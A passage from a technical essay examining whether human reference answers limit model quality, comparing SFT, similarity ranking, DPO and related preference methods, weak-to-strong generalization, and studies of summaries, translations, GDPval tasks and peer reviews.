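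Similarity ranking trains a model to order answers by their similarity to the reference. No answer is more similar to the reference than the reference itself, so it would rank first even if it isn't among the candidates. With several possible writers, the answer closest to theirs on average ranks first. Suppose the similarity between an answer of quality $q$ and a reference of quality $q^*$ is $1 - |q - q^*|/10$. An answer of quality 6 then has an average similarity of 0.91 to the ten writers' answers, and an answer of quality 9 has 0.67. A model that maximised this average similarity would always write answers of quality 6. That is slightly better than the average SFT answer, but the model would never write the best writer's answer, which SFT produces a tenth of the time.

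Preference training has no reference response in its objective. Let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. For both DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that the optimal model $P^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{P^*(y_w \mid x)}{P^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

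where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is again the frozen copy of the model. If 70% of raters prefer the first answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, the last factor is $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. A frozen copy that finds both answers equally probable thus leads to an optimal model that writes the preferred one 4,800 times as often. If raters can tell that an answer of quality 9 is better than one of quality 6, the optimum moves strongly towards the 9, and towards a 10 if the frozen copy ever writes one. The optimum depends on what raters favour and on what the frozen copy can already write, but no human answer caps it.

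### When closeness reverses the order

Now take a single reference of quality 6 and the same measure of similarity, and compare a weak model's outputs with a stronger model's:

| Outputs | Quality | Similarity to the reference | Order by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak model | 2, 3, 4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | correct |
| Stronger model | 5.5, 7, 8 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | backwards |

Ranking outputs by similarity to the reference gives the same result as ranking them by quality for the weak model, but it trains the stronger model to rank its worst output highest.

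The better of two outputs is closer to the reference only if the two outputs' average quality is below 6, so the ceiling sets in gradually. If a model's outputs have normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, ranking by similarity orders 99.8% of pairs correctly when the model's average is 4, 92% when it is 5, half when it is 6 and only 8% when it is 7. Training on fresh outputs would raise the model's average quickly at first, then more slowly, and hold it near 6.

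BRIO and SLiC, however, keep the same candidates throughout training. If those candidates have qualities of 2 to 4, every pair is always in the correct order, and no pair penalises quality above 6. The SFT term still pulls the model towards the reference, but the ranking loss could in principle make the model better than the reference, if what it learns from pairs of weak answers also applies to better ones.

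The example assumes that quality is a single number, that closeness depends only on quality, and that an answer two points better than the reference is as far from it as one two points worse. Real measures compare words or vectors, not quality. They also misrank answers that are worse than the reference, as when word overlap ranked the false answer about ice first. But they may penalize better answers less than the example does. With a recall measure, an answer that contains everything in the reference and adds a useful explanation could score almost as high as a copy.

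Once Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were mostly better than the references, ROUGE agreed with labelers only at chance level. This suggests that real measures stop tracking quality above the reference but don't quite start to favor worse responses. In the invented example, agreement would have fallen below chance.

### Averaging out mistakes

People who write references don't all make the same mistakes, so a model that learns from many of them could be right more often than any one of them. Suppose three experts each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

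$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If five experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time. If three such independent experts are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is less often than any one of them alone.

The gain from a majority vote depends heavily on whether the experts err independently. Suppose every expert gets the same fifth of the questions wrong, perhaps because they all learned from the same faulty textbook, and their errors on the rest are independent. If each is still right 70% of the time overall, a majority of three is right 76.6% of the time, and adding more experts can't raise that above 80%.

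If 70% of the writers give the right answer, a perfect SFT model gives it 70% of the time by default. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a model matching an equal mixture of experts can't have a higher average reward than the best of them. But a developer can lower the sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens even more probable. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always writes the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the writers.

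Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that this can make the model outperform its teachers in two cases. In the first, a single expert is right except for completely random errors. In the second, each expert knows one part of the subject and guesses elsewhere, so the guesses are spread over many answers while the knowledgeable expert's vote goes to one.

Their main experiment used chess, with human players' moves as the references. They trained models of 50 million parameters on game records from the website Lichess, keeping only games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of around 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third model, trained on players rated below 1,500, didn't exceed that rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform, and the moves in common positions did vary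 less as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1,000 may play roughly like one rated 1,500 who makes additional random blunders, but a player rated 1,500 may not differ from stronger players in the same way.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model limited to games rated below 1,000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern would be expected if the lower temperature removed occasional blunders. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say the result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

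Open-ended text is also harder than chess because people can give the same answer in different words. If three writers correctly explain why ice floats, each in different words, and two others write the same wrong sentence, the most common text is wrong. Voting on short answers, or on single facts as SCURank does, avoids some of this problem. A follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), calls the removal of errors "skill denoising" and adds two other routes, skill selection and skill generalization. It studies these routes with simulated experts and reports that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

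### Doing better than a weak teacher

Averaging needs several writers, or one whose mistakes are random. But a model can also outperform a single teacher with systematic faults, because the model already knows things from pretraining that the teacher doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They report the share of the gap that the weak labels recovered:

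$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the student with correct labels 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

The student beat its teacher in almost every setting. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, the share recovered was above 40% when student and teacher were close in size but near zero for the weakest teachers. Results were worst on OpenAI's own data for training a ChatGPT reward model, the task closest to judging open-ended answers, where the share was usually about 10%.

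The objective is ordinary SFT on the teacher's labels, and Burns and colleagues note that with infinite data it should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The student does better than the teacher because training stops before that point. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, as it began to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment, which requires knowing the correct labels, would have raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points. Larger students also copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did.

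When an extra loss term rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher, the student is no longer trained only to match the teacher's labels. Adding this term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest student.

Later theory mostly agrees that the student improves because it can't reproduce the teacher exactly. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), earlier studies traced the gain to errors that the student can't fit, and found that it grows with the mismatch between student and teacher. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a limited number of labels is enough to prevent exact copying, even when teacher and student are the same kind of linear model. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic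 Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error in simple two-layer networks can scale as the square of the teacher's, but that under some conditions the student doesn't improve. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the teacher must also generalise well and be well calibrated.

Practical results have been mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5B teacher model to train a 4B student to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. A team of Claude agents then searched for better methods and reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so part of that figure may come from selection. When Wen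 and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

The labels in these experiments are classes, chess moves or choices between two answers, not written responses. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may be too easy. Their strong models were pretrained on a lot of human-level text, so they only had to draw on knowledge they already had. A model trained on human references may also imitate people more easily than the strong models imitated their small teachers, because its pretraining included so much human writing. If so, it would copy more of the writers' faults.

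### Learning from a difference

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on preference pairs can improve a model even if it already writes better answers than either one in the pair, because it learns what makes one answer better than the other.

Their simplest test treats the number of bold section headings in an answer as its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average before training:

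| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings the model used towards the number in the examples. DPO on a pair that preferred three headings to two raised the number to 81, with nearly every word made a heading. The pair trained the model to use more headings, and nothing in the data indicated that three was enough.

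Real quality behaves less dramatically. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented 8B model, on pairs in which a small model wrote the preferred answer and an even smaller one from the same family the rejected answer. No person or judge compared them. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score of the preferred answers' writer | Tülu after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
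| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | larger models, chosen by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The best result matches that from the original data, which relied on much stronger models. The row above it is better evidence for going beyond the pair, because Llama 3B was weaker than Tülu and Tülu still gained 3.9 points. In the best result, Qwen 3B already scored slightly higher than Tülu did before training. Language models wrote all the answers in the pairs, and the benchmarks mainly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and instruction following. People did not judge whether the trained model's answers were better to read.

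#### Why it can work, and what stops it

A ranking loss raises the probability of one answer relative to another by changing parameters that also affect answers outside the pair. Suppose the quality $q$ of a model's answers is normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and training can only multiply each answer's probability by $e^{\theta q}$ and rescale. The average quality is then $5 + \theta$.

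The model is trained to rank an answer of quality 3 above one of quality 2. Before training, the gap between their log-probabilities is $-\tfrac{(3-5)^2}{2} + \tfrac{(2-5)^2}{2} = 2.5$, and training changes it to $2.5 + \theta$. If the loss requires a margin of 4, training stops at $\theta = 1.5$, when the average output has a quality of 6.5, although the best answer in the training data has a quality of only 3.

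In this example, only the margin stops the model, and with a margin of 10 it would reach an absurd average of 12.5. A flexible model might instead raise the probability of only that one answer and learn nothing general. Extrapolation needs a model of intermediate flexibility, with parameters that correspond roughly to quality.

Real differences between answers also contain more than quality. Geng and colleagues analyse this in logistic regression, where a classifier is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle to the correct direction. Training on pairs moves the student along

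$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. A teacher that is right 70% of the time is 54° away from the correct direction, and one that is right 60% of the time is 72° away. The part of $v$ that points in the correct direction is $\cos 54° - \cos 72°$, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however poor both are.

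The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. With many dimensions, these errors are nearly at right angles to the student's, so they do little harm at first. Their effect grows as training continues, so the student improves up to a point and then gets worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve a student that is already right 80% of the time.

Across 21 datasets, Tülu's score rose with the difference in quality between the paired answers, up to a difference of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training Tülu on answers from Qwen 72B paired with answers from Qwen 32B or 14B made it worse. Both answers in these pairs were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO made both less probable, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the training suppressed good behaviour along with bad.

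This implies that the rejected answer matters as much as the reference. Suppose the reference has a quality of 6 and the model's outputs a quality of 7. SPIN would pair the two and train the model to prefer the worse one. If the rejected answer were instead a corrupted copy of the reference with a quality of 4, the reference would be the better answer in the pair and could still improve the model. Geng and colleagues suggest building such pairs, either by corrupting existing texts or by having people lightly edit weak outputs.

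### How far trained models fall short of the order

Even when the pairs are ordered correctly, models may not learn the order. Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the well-known models they tested, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset with several raters per pair, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54% of pairs correctly with a correction for length and 42% without it. They calculated from the formula for the optimum that a perfectly trained version would rank about 98% or 99% correctly.

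During DPO training, Pythia 2.8B's loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start.

DPO measures improvement relative to the frozen copy. If the copy gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is $c$ higher than the preferred answer's, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$ or less. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 20$, that is about 0.13, compared with 0.69 at the start of training. With $c = 50$, it is below 0.01. In answers of 200 tokens, a gap of 20 is only 0.1 per token, so even mild errors in the frozen copy are hard to correct. BRIO's loss doesn't include a frozen copy, which may be part of why it improved BART's ranking so much more, though on easier pairs.

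A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well, because the pairs often contain text that it would never write. Higher ranking accuracy can also come with worse outputs. As Pythia moved further from the frozen copy, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, began to fall.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that the DPO loss can fall while the model still gives the worse answer a higher probability. This can be true even at the optimum. In the earlier example with 70% of raters and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's by a factor of 4,800, which isn't enough if the frozen copy makes the worse answer 10,000 times as probable. Yang and colleagues add a constraint that pushes the preferred answer's probability above the other's, and report improved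 benchmark results.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that the mix of pairs can also make DPO rank a worse answer above a better one. Its example has three answers, A, B and C, worth 1, 2 and 0, and a single-parameter model that can make A more probable only by making B less probable. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between A and C, DPO gave B, the best answer, a probability of 0.21 and A 0.47. With ten comparisons of each kind, B got 0.48. A large model is far more flexible, but it also has to fit many pairs with shared parameters. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the DPO objective improves while the model shifts probability to a third answer that is in none of the pairs and is worse than both of the answers compared.

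*FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, on the ground that DPO can't correct the others. If that is right, preference training mostly strengthens distinctions that the model could already make. The objective would not stop at the reference, but much of what training can achieve would still depend on the starting model.

### An experiment that would settle it

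No study found so far varies the quality of the references across the full range and has people judge the results. The closest is Geng and colleagues' study, which uses 21 datasets. SFT on answers from Qwen models improved Tülu only when the Qwen model was stronger than Tülu, and the gain grew with that model's strength. Tülu had already been through SFT on strong data, which probably made more SFT less useful. DPO helped even when the model that wrote the preferred answers was no stronger than Tülu, and once that model was as good as Tülu, using a better one added little. These results fit the idea that the reference is a ceiling for SFT but not for preference pairs, though the answers came from models rather than people, and benchmarks rather than people scored the results.

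Human judgments cover a narrower range of reference quality than GPT-4o's. RefAlign compared reference sets at two levels of quality, with GPT-4o as the judge. Human labelers preferred trained models' summaries to the TL;DR references, but those references represented only one level of quality, probably a low one.

A direct test would start with one model and one set of prompts. Experts would write or revise several references for each prompt to produce perhaps four levels of quality, from clearly worse than the model's own answers to clearly better. Other experts would grade the references blind before training, so that the writers' reputations didn't influence the levels. Separate copies of the model would then train on each level with each of four methods: SFT, similarity ranking on fixed candidates, a similarity reward on newly generated candidates, and preference pairs. The preference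 pairs should be tested both with the model's own output as the rejected answer and with a deliberately worsened reference in that role, because the delta learning results imply that the two will differ.

Judges who didn't know the source of any text would compare each trained model's answers with its references and with the starting model's answers. The texts would need to be of similar length, and the judges would need enough expertise to spot errors. Each condition would need about 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split. Each model should also be sampled at ordinary and low temperature, because otherwise a gain from averaging out mistakes could look like a gain from the training method.

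The most informative references would be slightly worse than the starting model's answers. If a ceiling exists, training on those references should make the model worse, and more training should make it worse still. If a method instead produces answers that judges prefer to both the references and the starting model's answers, the references don't limit that method at that level of quality.

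## How good a standard one human reference is

If references do set a ceiling, its height depends on who wrote them and why. Some human references are mediocre because the writer was in a hurry or was writing for another purpose. Even an excellent reference is only one of many good answers to most prompts, so training on it may teach the model to avoid the others. Hiring better writers helps with the first problem but not the second, because one text can't contain every good answer.

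### Scraped and commissioned news summaries

The references in CNN/DailyMail and XSum came with the news articles, and nobody wrote them to train a model. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowd workers rate these references alongside summaries by language models. Three workers judged whether each summary was faithful to its article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The table includes two models fine-tuned on such references, PEGASUS and BRIO, and Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions:

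| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSum: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| References | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| PEGASUS | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 | 58% | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| Instruct Davinci | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |

PEGASUS and BRIO beat the references on all six measures. These ratings are better evidence than BRIO's ROUGE scores that it improved on the references. But PEGASUS did about as well with ordinary SFT, so BRIO's ranking loss probably doesn't explain the improvement. More likely, training on many references averaged out faults that vary from article to article. For example, one CNN/DailyMail reference, about a £140,000 handbag, doesn't name the brand until the last sentence.

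Faults that most references share are harder to avoid. XSum's references are the articles' opening sentences, which often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. This probably explains much of their low faithfulness score of 37%. Models fine-tuned on such references were far less faithful than Instruct Davinci. When Zhang and colleagues put five XSum references into Instruct Davinci's prompt as examples, its faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%, while its coherence rose from 4.41 to 4.83. The model apparently copied the references' style and also began adding facts as they do.

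Zhang and colleagues sought better human summaries by hiring six freelance writers, chosen after a trial round, to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each. Crowd workers judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful, compared with 64% of the scraped references. They rated the freelancers' summaries 4.39 for coherence and the scraped references 3.59. Instruct Davinci's summaries scored about the same as the freelancers'.

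Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci, without knowing which was which. The two sets had almost the same average length. Overall, the annotators preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's about equally often, but they hardly agreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only by chance, was 0.07. Individual annotators had stable preferences that cancelled out in the average. One annotator, who had also written summaries for the study, rephrased heavily when writing but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, although these mostly copied from the article.

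A 50% win rate against a reference can therefore hide opposing preferences among judges. If half the judges prefer the reference 70% of the time and the other half prefer it 30% of the time, the average is 50%, although neither group finds the two responses equally good.

Better references also make similarity scores more useful. With XSum's own references, systems with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be less faithful (a rank correlation of −0.27). When Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation became clearly positive. A method that ranks candidates by closeness to the reference could therefore reward or discourage made-up content, depending on which human references it uses.

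### Translations that beat the reference

These news results are from early 2023 and concern references that nobody wrote for the purpose. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined more careful human work, the translations in FLORES-200, with 2,009 sentences for each language pair. They compared these with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13B translation model. The judges were KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, two large models that score a translation without seeing a reference. The percentages show how often each judge scored the machine translation above the human one, averaged over German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian:

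| Direction | Translator | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Into English | ALMA | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| Into English | GPT-4 | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| From English | ALMA | 42.2% | 35.5% |
| From English | GPT-4 | 49.1% | 38.1% |

The references did better in translation from English than into English, though most of the into-English ones may still be fine. XCOMET gave GPT-4's English translations an average score of 94.7 and the references 88.8, but it scored GPT-4 higher on only 54% of sentences. A minority of references with very low scores probably accounts for much of the gap in averages.

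In one example, a Chinese sentence gives both the name and the abbreviation of Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. The human reference, "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years," leaves out the council's name, while the ALMA and GPT-4 translations both include it. The reference could still work well in a longer text that has already introduced the abbreviation, but it is a poor target for a model that is given only this sentence.

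#### Ranking the reference as one of three

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) compares the reference with two model translations instead of assuming that it is best. For each source sentence, the two judge models score the reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's translation. The translation with the highest average score becomes the preferred response $y_w$, the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response $y_l$, and the third is discarded, so the reference can end up in any of these roles. References made up only 17% to 27% of the translations in the resulting data, depending on the language pair.

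The loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The first term is the DPO loss without the frozen copy, and the second is the SFT loss on the preferred translation. If the model gives the preferred translation a log-probability of −18 and the rejected one −12, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the first term is $\ln(1 + e^{0.6})$, about 1.04. If the two log-probabilities were swapped, the term would be 0.44. DPO would start at 0.69 in both cases, so only CPO starts with a larger penalty on pairs the model ranks wrongly.

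Xu and colleagues trained ALMA on about 20,000 such pairs, plus 1,000 that people had labelled. The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores on separate test sets:

| Translations | From English | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| ALMA | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| ALMA, SFT on the preferred translations | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| ALMA, DPO | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| ALMA, CPO | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

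SFT on the best of the three translations made little difference, so replacing poor references with better targets was not enough. CPO improved translation both into and from English, and with it ALMA surpassed the references when translating from English.

Xu and colleagues had used KIWI-XXL to help choose the training pairs, so ALMA could have learned to produce translations that KIWI-XXL overrates. When they chose the pairs with XCOMET alone, the KIWI-XXL score for translations from English was still 85.4, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on one metric's biases. They also had four bilingual speakers rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6. The original ALMA averaged 4.86 and the CPO version 5.16. The CPO version was better on 37.5% of the sentences, worse on 22.2% and tied on the rest. But the speakers didn't rate the references, so the study has no human evidence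 that any of the machine translations were better than the references.

The rejected translation also has to be fairly good. When Xu and colleagues instead made it by randomly deleting and swapping words in the preferred translation, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English rose only to 83.1. So if rejected answers are made by corrupting good texts, as Geng and colleagues suggest, the corruption may need to be more realistic.

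### Work that takes a professional hours

News highlights and single translated sentences don't show what experts can do when a task takes hours. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals in 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of human work. The professionals had an average of 14 years of experience, and the tasks took seven hours on average.

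For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the human work with a model's. The work was unlabelled, although some models had recognisable habits. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three graders judged each output, making 1,980 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the 2025 models, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders therefore preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* lists 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for the older GPT-4o. (The article calls these wins, but they include ties.)

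Newer models have exceeded these figures. In updated GDPval results, several score above 50% and the best wins or ties about 74% of its comparisons with professionals, so graders still prefer the human work about a quarter of the time. Scores from a related test, GDPval-AA, are not comparable with these because they rate models against other models. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026), for example, reports a rating for Claude Opus 4.6 that implies a win rate of about 70% against GPT-5.2.

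These results make it risky to treat an expert's work as the winner in every preference pair. That label would have been wrong or arbitrary in nearly half of the comparisons with Claude Opus 4.1's outputs, and in about three quarters of those with the best newer model's. A single grader's verdict isn't a reliable replacement, because two graders agreed only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that every grader sides with the majority view with the same probability $p$, then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$ and $p$ is about 0.82, so one verdict in five or six would go against the majority.

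The professionals led in 2025 partly because they completed the tasks more thoroughly. Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written reasons and found that models lost most often because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini's and Grok's responses often lacked a promised file, ignored the data supplied or used the wrong format. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files and their layout raised its win rate by 5 points. But all the models also sometimes made errors of substance, by inventing data or miscalculating.

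An overall percentage doesn't show in which occupations people still do better work than the models. People probably keep a larger lead on work that GDPval leaves out, such as tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to colleagues. The models also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. People may still lead in creative writing, as the graduate students did in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*.

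Medicine would be an important test, because few lay judges can tell a good medical answer from a bad one. But Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment compared training methods, and did not directly compare the references with a model's answers.

### What training on one answer does to the others

Even a reference better than anything the model can write leaves out other good answers. *Rethinking Structured Generation* (Rahman and Pokharel, 2026) analyses what happens to those answers when a model learns to turn ordinary language into charts or database queries. For example, "Sales increased in summer and declined in winter" could correctly be charted by month or by season.

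In their setup, a language model writes several candidates and a second model, the scorer, gives each candidate $s$ a score $z_s$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{r} e^{z_r}}$$

Training with a single reference uses the loss $-\log P_{\text{ref}}$, which equals $-z_{\text{ref}} + \log \sum_r e^{z_r}$. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_{\text{ref}}} = P_{\text{ref}} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_s} = P_s \;\text{ for every other candidate}$$

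The second gradient is always positive, so gradient descent lowers the score of every candidate except the reference, including the correct ones. Their alternative loss is $-\log Q$, where $Q = \sum_{s \text{ valid}} P_s$ is the total probability of all the valid candidates. The gradient for a valid candidate is $P_s(1 - 1/Q)$, which is never positive, so gradient descent doesn't lower its score.

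Suppose a scorer has three answers about ice to choose from. These are the reference, candidate A, which is also right, and candidate C, which is false. One step of size 1 has the following effect:

| Answer | Probability before | Score change, one reference | Probability after | Score change, both valid | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.68 | +0.125 | 0.54 |
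| Candidate A | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.18 | +0.075 | 0.31 |
| Candidate C | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.14 | −0.20 | 0.16 |

With one reference, A's score falls further than C's because the penalty on each answer equals its current probability. The better the scorer already recognises good alternatives, the more the loss lowers their scores.

The second loss raises the probability of both valid answers, but it raises the more probable one by more, so the reference goes from 1.67 times as probable as A to 1.75 times. The loss would also be zero if the scorer always chose the same valid answer.

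In Rahman and Pokharel's experiments, Llama 2 13B wrote five candidates for each input. Training on all the valid candidates instead of one reference raised the share of outputs that exactly matched the dataset's reference from 57.1% to 58.9% on a chart dataset and from 68.8% to 70.3% on Spider, a database dataset that people labelled. Changing the evaluation had a larger effect. When any valid output counted as correct, the final system's scores rose to 68.4% and 78.2%, which means that 8 to 10 of every 100 outputs were valid but had been marked wrong because they didn't match the single reference.

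The proof covers a choice among a short list of candidates, each with its own score. SFT on text instead trains token probabilities that many answers share. Training on "less dense" in the reference about ice could therefore make A more probable too, since A contains the same words. When the reference gains probability, some other responses must lose it, but these need not be the good alternatives.

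Other prompts in the dataset can also protect alternative answers. Suppose that 60% of writers answer questions like this one with a bare reason and 40% add an explanation. If the model treats such questions alike, the average gradient for the score of an explained answer is its probability minus 0.4, so training lowers its probability only while it is above 40%. One reference per prompt then preserves both kinds of answer. This protection fails when an alternative is rare across the dataset or depends on details that no other prompt shares.

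### One reference, several, or a merged one

Collecting several references for each prompt seems like the obvious way to cover more good answers. Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *One Reference or Many?*, tested this on peer reviews of machine-learning papers, where each paper has about four human reviews. They compared four versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- one with no further training;
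- one trained by SFT on a single review per paper, from the most confident reviewer;
- one trained on all the reviews, each as a separate target;
- one trained on a merged review.

SEA-S, a language model built for this purpose, wrote the merged reviews. Each is supposed to include every distinct point once, add nothing new and keep the better-supported claim when reviewers disagree.

Thirty graduate researchers ranked the outputs for 50 papers from 1 (best) to 4, with three researchers per paper. The average ranks were:

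| Part of the review | Merged reference | No training | One reference | Several references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 2.08 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 2.85 |
| Strengths | 1.53 | 2.33 | 2.98 | 3.16 |
| Weaknesses | 1.71 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| Questions | 1.48 | 2.40 | 2.92 | 3.20 |
| Overall | 1.70 | 2.51 | 2.81 | 2.98 |

The researchers ranked the outputs only by how many of the original reviewers' points they covered. This favours longer outputs and the model trained to cover every point. That model's reviews averaged 705 tokens, compared with 508 for the model trained on several references and 435 for the untrained one. The study doesn't show that the reviews from the model trained to cover every point were more accurate or more useful to authors. SEA-S doesn't check the reviewers' claims, so a mistake that no other reviewer contradicts can end up in the merged target.

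#### Why more references didn't help by themselves

SFT on separate references trains the model to write like one reviewer picked at random. Suppose a paper has ten points worth making and each of four reviewers independently mentions each point with a probability of 30%. Each review then covers three points on average, and so does the output of a model that perfectly matches the mix of reviews, however many it trains on. A review that merges all four would cover $10(1 - 0.7^4)$, or about 7.6, points on average. Training on several separate references can keep more kinds of answer probable, but it doesn't make any single output more complete.

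This doesn't explain why the model trained on several references ranked below the untrained one. Chitale and colleagues suggest that targets that disagree with each other add noise to training. The model may also have copied reviewers' habits. In the paper's printed example, the model trained on one reference wrote only "Please see the weaknesses" in the questions section, and the model trained on several wrote only "See the weakness". The untrained model asked a real question. Reviewers presumably write such lines when they have already made their points elsewhere, and a model trained on individual reviews learns to do the same. On weaknesses, where this shortcut isn't available, both trained models did slightly better than the untrained one.

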